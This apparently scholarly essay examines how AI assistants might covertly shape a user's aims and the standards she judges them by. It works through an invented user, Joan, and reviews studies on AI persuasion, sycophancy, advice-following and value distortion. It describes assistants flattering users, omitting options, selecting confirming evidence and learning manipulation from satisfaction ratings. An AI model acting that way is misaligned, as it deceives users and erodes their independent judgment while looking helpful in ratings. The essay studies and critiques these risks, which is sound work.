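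Joan's consent may also be faulty because of how it came about. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) discusses people whose consent rests on genuine preferences with untroubling content, such as a preference for putting productivity first in their own lives. If such consent is less than fully effective, the fault must lie in how the preferences arose. A sound request has to rest on standards that the assistant did not supply. Joan's request is unsound if the assistant spent the previous six months describing her respect for paid work as a hang-up, because the assistant would then have helped to produce the permission it relies on.

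Her gratitude a year later is weak evidence that the change was legitimate, because she judges the change by the values it gave her. It would have been better if the earlier Joan had set terms by writing down which changes would go too far, asking her brother to watch for them, and fixing a date for the assistant to stop. A request with no end date is closer to the willing slave's choice than to Ulysses' orders to his crew, which would lapse once the ship had passed the sirens.

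A fixed end date raises a problem if Joan, whose values have changed, wants the assistant to continue. She has a fair claim to be heard, since her wish is not a passing compulsion. But if her wish always prevailed, the earlier terms would protect nobody. The best compromise seems to be a pause of some months, during which nobody tries to restore her old values, after which Joan decides whether to ask again.

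### Training on satisfaction ratings

Suppose, finally, that nobody had any plans for Joan. People rated how satisfied they were with the assistant's replies, and the developer trained it to give more of the kinds that scored well. It now omits awkward options, exaggerates talent and drops unwelcome questions only because such replies got high ratings.

Most of the verdicts stay the same. The faculties test and the tests of Christman, Mele and Colburn concern what happened to Joan, which has not changed. The engineer's explanation of her approval would now include the ratings, but it might still leave out her reasons. Garnett's account requires that someone intend the result, so on that account there would be no foreign will. The responsibility test is harder to apply, since nobody decided that Joan should approve of the canal. But Dworkin meant it as a practical distinction, and the developer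 chose what to reward and can change it, so it makes sense to hold the developer responsible.

Training an assistant on ratings doesn't in itself violate the condition. People also give high scores to honest help, and an assistant that had learned from ratings to offer six projects with reasons would leave Joan as free as she was in the first version. The danger is that an assistant can raise its satisfaction score either by finding a project that suits Joan or by making her easier to please, and the score would be the same either way.

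The table below shows whether Joan's endorsement is independent under each test. For training on ratings, the answer is the same as in the row that describes what the assistant learned to do, except under the responsibility test.

| What the assistant does | Faculties test | Responsibility test | Christman | Mele | Colburn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers honest options with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
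| Omits an option to steer her | Depends | No | Usually | Yes | Depends |
| Lies about her talent | Depends | No | Depends | Yes | No |
| Tunes praise and questions | Depends | No | Depends | Yes | Usually not |
| Threatens her, and she comes to approve | Depends | Depends | Depends | Usually | Depends |
| Changes her values at her request | Depends | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |

The accounts agree fully only about honest advice. Mele's account permits nearly all the guidance because Joan can still shed what she has acquired. It would permit less if years of such guidance had left her unable to change her outlook.

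### Shaping aims, endorsements or both

An assistant can shape Joan's aims without changing the standards she uses to judge them. For example, it might show her so many photographs of locks and barges that she starts to daydream about the canal. Dworkin's condition allows this because it applies to how she comes to endorse an aim, not to how she acquires it. She can still use the standards she had before the conversation to decide whether the daydream is worth acting on.

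The assistant could instead shape only Joan's endorsement. Suppose she has wanted to write about the canal since she was a girl but has always thought it a waste of time. If the assistant tunes its praise to make her approve, her endorsement is no more independent than that of the gambler whose hypnotist made him approve of gambling. But her desire didn't come from the assistant, and it may conflict with her new standards in ways that make her hesitate.

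People often begin to doubt an aim because what attracts them does not match what they think worthwhile. An AI system that influences both can remove that conflict by fitting the aim to the standards and the standards to the aim. Koralus sees a risk of this kind in AI decision aids. People partly discover their values by making decisions, so an aid that takes part in enough decisions could come to shape the criteria by which its users judge their choices, including the choice to keep using it.

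### What her approval is worth

When Joan approves of an aim, her approval makes the aim her own and gives her evidence about whether it is good for her. A numerical example shows how she can lose that evidence.

A project fits Joan if it suits her abilities and stamina and would still absorb her in five years. Suppose that fifty of a hundred possible projects fit. Using her own standards, she would approve of 80 percent of the fitting projects and 20 percent of the others, or forty that fit and ten that don't. A project she approves of therefore has a forty in fifty, or 80 percent, chance of fitting.

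Now suppose the assistant has tuned her standards so that she approves 90 percent of projects of either kind. She approves forty-five that fit and forty-five that don't, so the chance that an approved project fits is 50 percent, the same as before she gave it any thought. She now recognises forty-five of the good projects instead of forty, but she turns down only five of the bad ones.

Joan has also lost a way of checking the assistant. Before the tuning, if 90 of every 100 suggestions fit her, she would approve 74. If only 10 fit, she would approve 26 and soon wonder why the assistant kept proposing things she disliked. After the tuning, she approves 90 in either case. Her projects will fit her as often as the assistant's suggestions do, and she can't tell how often that is.

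The developer may not notice either if it measures success by approval. An assistant that starts with an even mix of projects and tunes Joan's standards will seem to have improved, since she now likes ninety suggestions in a hundred instead of fifty. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes the general point about economic welfare that when AI systems persuade people and alter their options while also responding to their wants, people's choices are no longer always independent evidence of what is good for them. The systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped create.

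Approval can be a person's own without being evidence that a project fits her, and the reverse is also possible. Joan's friend Dot has been wildly enthusiastic since childhood and approves of 90 percent of whatever anyone proposes. Her approval is useless as evidence of fit, but nobody instilled her enthusiasm, and it is as much her own as any trait she has. An assistant might covertly sharpen Joan's standards by methods she would reject if she knew of them. If she then approved of 95 percent of fitting projects and 5 percent of the others, her approval would be 95 percent reliable but not independent.

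Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes that authentic preferences are exactly those whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better, and that these are the preferences without covert explanations. On this view, the sharpened Joan would gain nothing from the satisfaction of her preference itself. That is hard to accept when her project absorbs her for years, unless the benefit comes from the archive and the letters instead.

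The example treats the fit between a person and a project as fixed, but people also grow into projects. Months of encouragement might give Joan more patience with old handwriting, and the canal project would then fit her better. The tuning may therefore reduce fit less than it seems to, though praise is less likely to change her eyesight or her dislike of cold rooms.

### Whether parents refute the charge against joint shaping

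One could argue that shaping both a person's aims and her standards violates procedural independence whatever the method. Endorsement is supposed to be a check on a desire, and it is a weak check if the influence that produced the desire also shaped the standards she judges it by. It is also hard to see what makes Joan's conclusion about the canal her own if everything in her judgment came from the assistant.

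But parents do this to every child. They take a daughter to the allotment and also teach her that growing things is a good use of a Saturday. If joint shaping were a violation in itself, nobody's endorsements would be independent. A defender of the charge could reply that small children have no standards yet, while Joan has had fifty-six years to form hers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because it would excuse a sect that raises a child from birth never to doubt its founder.

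A better explanation is that ordinary parents can't fit a child's standards to each of her aims. They teach general rules, such as finishing what you start and asking whether a job does anyone any good, and the child can use these rules to judge her parents' own suggestions. If a father taught his daughter to ask whether work is useful, she can ask that about his firm when he invites her to join it. She also has friends, teachers and grandparents who disagree with him. So she can reject her parents' suggestions even though they shaped both her aims and her standards. The sect's child can't, because the standards her parents taught her protect their teaching from criticism.

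An AI assistant could resemble the ordinary parents. It might teach Joan to ask of every project what a bad month would be like and who would miss the result. If she then used those questions to reject three of its ideas, it would have shaped both her projects and the standards she judges them by, yet left her more independent than before. So the charge is too strong. Shaping both violates the condition when it leaves a person unable to find fault with what the same source proposes.

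Joint shaping by an AI system still calls for more suspicion than joint shaping by parents. The assistant can adjust Joan's standards one conversation at a time, it may be scored higher for doing so, and she may hear from nobody else. It seems fair to expect the developer to show that users can still say no. With Joan's agreement, the assistant could sometimes suggest projects that plainly don't suit her, and an independent reviewer could check how often she turns them down.

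### Disclosure, rival advisers and time

Telling Joan how the assistant influenced her is the most obvious remedy, and it works best when the influence was on her aims alone. Colburn discusses a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. If the management confesses, some of the audience may still want ice cream, but the explanation for their desire must change. Either they have their own reasons for wanting it, or they reject the desire and it becomes an unwanted craving. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with a preference formed this way. He distinguishes what caused someone to form a preference from what causes her to keep it, and suggests that reflection should cover both the preference and the process that produced it. Even someone who thinks a covert origin is a fault can accept that Joan may keep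 the canal for reasons that have nothing to do with how she came to it.

Disclosure is much weaker when the assistant has also shaped Joan's standards, since she will use them to judge the disclosure. If she has come to regard doubt as ingratitude, she may read the engineer's account and be touched that the assistant took so much trouble. The wording matters too. Koralus expects a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges" to be as pointless as the cookie banners that people click away. A specific disclosure, such as "I stopped asking about the reading room in February because you went quiet," gives Joan something to think about.

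A rival adviser can restore the evidence Joan has lost. Suppose her brother judges independently and as accurately as she once did, approving of 80 percent of fitting projects and 20 percent of the others. If he and the tuned Joan both approve of the canal, the chance that it fits is 80 percent again, but all of the improvement comes from his judgment. His view helps to restore her ownership only if it leads her to reconsider something she had stopped thinking about.

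The remedy also requires the advisers to differ. If Joan still had her old standards, independent agreement with her brother would raise the chance that a project fits to about 94 percent. A second assistant that also approved 90 percent of everything would add nothing to the tuned Joan's judgment, because both would approve 81 percent of fitting projects and 81 percent of unfitting ones. Koralus warns that models trained on the same data may be highly correlated, so assistants from three companies may not give three independent opinions.

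Time away from the assistant helps with pressure and excitement. A fortnight would let fear of a threat subside and let Joan reflect in other company, as Christman's test requires. Time away does little for standards that have already settled, because she will still apply them when the fortnight ends. It is more useful if she spends it doing the work. A month in the reading room will teach her things about cold hands and clerks' illegible handwriting that no conversation can, and conditions there won't change to suit her. This matches Koralus's concern that people who meet every decision through an AI system learn less from contact with reality.

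### Requiring that she approve afterwards

AI researchers have begun to include this problem in formal models. Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or intend, treats a person's preferences as a fixed target. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats them as changing during the interaction, partly because of what the system does, and limits how the system may pursue the person's well-being.

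One of their limits is "reflective endorsement", which they write as D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε. Here τ is the whole course of the interaction, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D measures how far she would then prefer an available alternative to what happened, and ε is the most the system may let D reach. This rules out guidance that Joan comes to regret, such as advice that leads her to spend eight months on a project she ends up hating. It does not rule out the thorough hypnotist, because D falls to zero if the assistant shapes her preferences well enough to fit what happened. The limit is easier to satisfy the more completely the assistant has changed her.

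Kanwal and Tran add three other limits. One requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that feed a person's preferences, which would rule out the lie about Joan's talent. Another requires the system to preserve the person's future options when it is unsure what she wants. The last compares how her preferences develop with how they would have developed under some baseline, and caps both the total difference and the size of each step. They leave the baseline open. It might be no intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

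The cap would stop a hypnotist who drastically changed Joan's preferences overnight, but it measures only how far her preferences move, not how they are moved. A frank conversation about the hospice might change her life in an afternoon and exceed the cap, while slightly slanted questions at the right moment might stay well below it. Dworkin's condition would permit the conversation but not the slanted questions. Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but fails people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Joan's belief that unpaid hours are worthless may be a mild case of this.

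Judging the outcome by her earlier preferences as well would stop the hypnotist, but it could also block help that Joan wants. Kanwal and Tran describe a model by Carroll and colleagues that allows a system to influence people only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences they might have. Doing nothing always qualifies, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often favor it. If the Joan who came from the payroll office objected to learning to enjoy unpaid work, the assistant would have to refuse the help she asked for. Her own prior request offers a middle course, because in it the earlier Joan can say which changes in her standards she would accept.

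### An assistant that works like a tutor

Koralus wants developers to build "truth-seeking" agents instead of systems that steer people towards good outcomes. His model is a philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student knows the main questions about a subject and can answer them. The tutor's own opinion affects which questions come up, but neither of them considers it a failure if the student reaches a different conclusion. The aim is for the student to reach a view that would stay the same if they considered any of an appropriate range of further questions. Koralus calls this "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning.

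The agent would draw its questions from what Koralus calls inquiry complexes, structured sets of questions that a community of truth-seekers has learned to ask about a subject. Joan's agent might take some from local historians, who would ask whether the letters survive in full, and some from retired people, who would ask about February. It would not have to ask everything, since Koralus holds that someone enjoying dinner with friends need not consider whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. But Joan should be able to respond to a relevant question when one arises.

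This closely matches Dworkin's distinction between promoting and subverting critical reflection, and developers can use it to decide what to build. The assistant that dropped the subject of February would fail, even though it said nothing false. Koralus insists that the agent must itself seek the truth, since a sophist can ask the same questions as a philosopher for a different purpose. He wants users to own and control their agents, with enough privacy to protect freedom of thought. He also wants a market of competing agents and inquiry complexes. These safeguards would make it harder for one company to shape millions of people's standards at once.

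It is hard to decide which questions are appropriate. Koralus concedes that nobody can settle this completely, because any inquiry into it would have limits that are also open to question. He wants each agent to work from its user's own inquiry complexes and those of communities she wishes to join. This is a good safeguard for Joan at the start, since the questions come from people other than the developer. But if a convert wishes to belong to a sect, the sect would supply a short list of questions, starting with whether she is proud or humble. An agent that she owned and controlled would then help her reach a stable view of the founder.

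## Evidence on how AI systems change what people want and approve

Joan is invented, but researchers have tested parts of her situation on real people, usually in a single conversation. They measure whether people change their minds about a policy, follow advice, or become surer that they were right in a quarrel. Dworkin's condition applies only when an influence changes what a person endorses, so some of these results are more relevant to it than others. If a chatbot persuades a voter to support rent control, her view of housing policy has changed, but she may judge her own desires as she did before.

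### Political persuasion

The largest experiments concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. That figure describes models that newer systems have since replaced, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The findings about how the models persuaded people matter more for procedural independence.

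The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. With that instruction, they moved people's views 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point.

One of the experiments resembles how Joan's assistant varied its praise and kept whatever worked. At each turn, the model wrote at least twelve replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models and much less to the effect of commercial ones. The gain is modest, but the second model had learned from conversations with other people, while Joan's assistant learned from her own reactions over many evenings. Nine-minute conversations with strangers can't show how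 much that would add.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. Fifty-six elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them, moved listeners' stated opinions 8.3 points. The AI systems moved them about 4.6 points further. The influence also affected donations in the last experiment, where listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than a control group, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

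The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. They replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and reply length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Persuading people with information looks legitimate by Dworkin's standards, since he contrasted deception with true information and rational inquiry. But in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied. In 2025, instructing a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but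 no more persuasive. The number of claims seems to have mattered most. An influence like that can promote a worthless aim almost as easily as a good one, which is the feature that harmful manipulation, deception and coercion have in common.

The listeners may still have reasoned soundly. They had a few minutes and no easy way to check 37 claims, and anyone who looked them up later could reject the false ones. The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best, so the weakness may come from fast conversation in general.

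The effects fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, people kept between 36 and 42 percent of the original change. In the 2026 follow-up, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had also disappeared when the researchers gave people a new donation decision about four and a half months later. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change anyone's standards permanently. But Joan talks to her assistant every evening, so the assistant could renew an effect before it faded.

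### Suggested sentences and selected evidence

In those experiments, the persuaders argued openly. An AI system can also influence people while helping them with something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant configured to favour one answer. The assistant shifted the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. The model is now long out of date, and the survey came right after the writing task, so the experiment does not show how long the shift lasted.

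*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how such an assistant influences people. Someone writing alone searches her memory for ideas, but someone whose assistant keeps suggesting text spends more time evaluating and elaborating on its ideas. The paper also cites earlier work in which assistants nudged people to write about themselves from different perspectives, which is closer to Dworkin's subject than opinions about social media are. Suppose Joan writes a page on why the canal matters to her, and the assistant keeps suggesting sentences about leaving something behind. She accepts them because they sound right, and a month later she remembers them as her reasons. She approved each sentence, but she might have found different reasons if she had written alone.

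An assistant can also mislead people by choosing which true examples to show them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Participants who received random examples of the rule found it 29.5 percent of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved just like one that the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses.

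A numerical example shows why this is hard to resist. Suppose a woman guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", and the chatbot gives her 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sequences fit the real rule, but each is, say, ten times more likely under her rule than under the real one. If she began by thinking the two rules equally probable, and takes the examples for a fair sample, she should now favour the wrong rule by a hundred to one. Her evidence is true, and her only mistake was to assume that the examples did not depend on her guess.

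Joan's assistant could do the same without lying or having a hidden plan. Once she has mentioned the canal, it only has to keep finding good reasons for the canal. Like the lawyer whose friend bought her sculptures, Joan could reflect flawlessly and still reach an endorsement based on a biased sample.

### Flattery and being in the right

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with people or flatters them when that isn't warranted. Myra Cheng and her colleagues describe the best-known experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), *Science* published the research in March 2026.

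In one experiment, people had live conversations with an assistant about a personal conflict. Those with a sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they had been right (a regression effect of 1.06) and less willing to repair the relationship (−0.51). Both effects are several times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. People also rated the sycophantic assistant higher in quality, trusted it more on moral questions, and were more eager to use it again.

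This experiment comes closer to measuring endorsement than the political ones because people were judging their own conduct. But the ratings don't show whether their standards had changed. Suppose a man demanded that his brother repay a loan in the middle of their mother's birthday lunch. A flattering assistant tells him he did nothing wrong, and he becomes surer that he was right. He may have changed his view of the facts and now believe that his brother behaved worse than he had thought. He may just feel better about himself. Or he may have come to think that humiliating relatives is an acceptable way to collect a debt. Only the third is a change in his standards. The researchers could test for it by asking participants about a stranger who did the same thing they did, since people with new standards should judge the stranger more leniently too.

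Flattery may also reduce a person's contact with people who would disagree with her. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect over time. It compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several points of view without taking sides, and two of its studies also included an assistant that challenged people's views. Without the neutral assistant, a difference between the other two could mean either that agreement had changed people or that argument had put them off. If Joan finds talking to her sceptical brother more tiring each month, she is losing the adviser best placed to notice that her standards have shifted.

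*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users lost motivation and questioned whether their work was any good after realising that their confidence rested on the chatbot's flattery. Colburn's test would lead us to expect this when an endorsement depends on hiding its cause. But other users valued the validation, and some found it therapeutic. Since the paper draws on users' own accounts, it can't show how common either reaction is.

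### Following personal advice

People act on what AI systems tell them about their own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of them said they had followed its advice. In the control group, which talked to a chatbot about hobbies, 59.5 percent said they had followed its suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60 percent of the time.

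This is a large influence on behaviour but weak evidence about endorsement. A man who wants to sleep better and follows advice to leave his phone in the kitchen has found a means to an aim he already had. The trial did not measure whether anyone's aims had changed. Participants did rate whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. Those who had followed advice gave ratings about one point out of five higher than those who had not, but the difference was the same in the hobby group. People who received personal advice also showed no lasting gain in well-being over those who chatted about their hobbies.

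*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. Some assistants had access to earlier conversations, some had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the person. People's views of the assistant's competence and usefulness, and their sense of closeness to it, changed mainly because they kept using it. Personalisation had less effect on these views, but it affected how people shared information and sought advice. Seeking advice from the assistant also affected how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people.

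This suggests that, for Joan, the habit of talking to the assistant every evening may matter more than what it knows about her, though five days is a short time to test that. In a pilot, the researchers also saw the model escalate the emotional content of conversations without being asked to. They sensibly changed its instructions to prevent this, so the main trial tested a calmer assistant than the one they started with.

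### Delegated value judgments in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an observational study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, comes closest to measuring influence on people's standards. The researchers used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments, and actions that did not fit a person's values. In one of their examples of a distorted value judgment, a person who thinks a forest matters for its ecology is pressed, in discussion with an assistant and without being aware of it, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Her beliefs about the forest are still accurate, but she now weighs the facts differently.

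A classifier can't observe a person's real values in a transcript, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, this meant how far users left moral questions to the assistant. In severe cases, Claude acted as a moral arbiter. It labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong and rarely objected to Claude's answers. These severe cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

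The classifiers found some distorted beliefs and actions in this sample, but no actual distortion of a value judgment. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that none occurred. Their method recognised actual distortion from signs in the conversation, such as a user saying she regretted taking the assistant's word, so it would miss a user who was grateful for her new outlook. The classifiers also read each conversation on its own, so they might miss a gradual change over many conversations.

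The measure of potential has the opposite weakness, because it can count delegation that does not threaten independence. Someone who asks an assistant whether she was rude may treat the answer as one opinion among several. So the study shows where people might lose independence, but not how often they do.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

People often fail to notice flattery. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes novices who worked on problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. The vast majority could not tell the chatbots' styles apart, and they found both equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But many of them had noticed flattery from chatbots outside the experiment when those chatbots contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. Joan could test the assistant by arguing for the canal one evening and against it the next, to see whether it praised her both times.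 If she never changed her position, its praise would be consistent and she would have no such clue.

The limited evidence on warnings is discouraging. In the UK advice trial, the researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI system and should be treated with caution, and three-quarters followed the advice anyway. Since everyone got the warning, the trial can't show how many would have followed the advice without it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found that labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

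Neither result covers more specific warnings. A label gives the source of an argument, and people may reasonably think a good argument from a machine is still a good argument. Someone who learns that a chatbot has been picking examples to fit her guess has a reason to discount them. The number experiment would be a good way to test whether such a warning helps, because the researchers know the right answer. They could tell half the participants how the chatbot picks its examples and compare how many in each group find the rule.

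For now, changing the assistant may be more effective than warning the user. Cheng's team found that they could modify models to flatter people less, and that even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical (Stanford University, 2026).

### Whether favourable ratings protect people

Most of the evidence suggests that people don't dislike being influenced in these ways, so developers may not be able to detect the problem from ratings. People gave higher ratings to the assistant that flattered them, and in the 2026 persuasion experiments they found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable than the professional fundraisers.

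Sharma and colleagues found the same tendency outside the laboratory. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when the classifiers identified an actual distortion of someone's values or actions. But the signs of such distortion often included regret, so those users had already noticed something was wrong. Ratings are least informative about users who have not noticed a distortion and may never do so, and these users most need protection.

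The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. They gave 360 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, each designed to invite it to take over a user's judgment, and sampled 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model rated highest hardly changed how often Claude took over the user's judgment. Training on such a model might therefore not make the problem worse, but it would not correct it either.

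People also rate honest help highly, so a developer who wanted to use approval as a safeguard would have to find out whether people still approve after learning how the assistant influenced them.

### The gap between attitudes and endorsements

None of these studies directly measures whether an AI system changed the standards by which people approve of their own aims. The political experiments measured opinions and donations, and the advice trial measured behaviour. Cheng's experiments measured how people judged their own conduct in a conflict, and the Claude study measured how often people handed over moral judgments. Together they make it plausible that an assistant could shape what people endorse, but they don't show how often this happens or how long it lasts.

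Endorsements may not fade as political opinions do. Someone whose view of a housing policy has shifted will hear the other side on the news. Joan may hear nobody argue against the canal, and each month she spends in the archive gives her another reason to think she chose well. But her standards have had fifty-six years to settle, and may be much harder to move than her opinion on a policy she has barely thought about.

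A direct test would have to measure whether people can still tell which projects suit them, as well as how much they approve of. Researchers could ask people to judge a long list of projects, some plainly suited to them and some plainly not, before and after several months with an assistant. Someone who came to approve of 90 percent of both kinds would seem more enthusiastic, but she would no longer be telling them apart, like Joan after the assistant tuned her standards. If she approved of more of the suitable projects and fewer of the others, she would have become a better judge. The researchers could then tell her what the assistant had done and ask her again, as Colburn's test suggests. They could also ask what she would have said at the beginning and compare that with her original answers, to find out whether she had noticed any change.

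Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. Researchers normally explain the study to participants at the end, as Akbulut and colleagues did, and let them withdraw their data. This works well when participants have only heard a one-sided case about a policy, but poorly when the experiment has changed the standards they use to decide whether they mind what was done. Participants would need to set their terms beforehand, like Joan when she asked the assistant to change her values.
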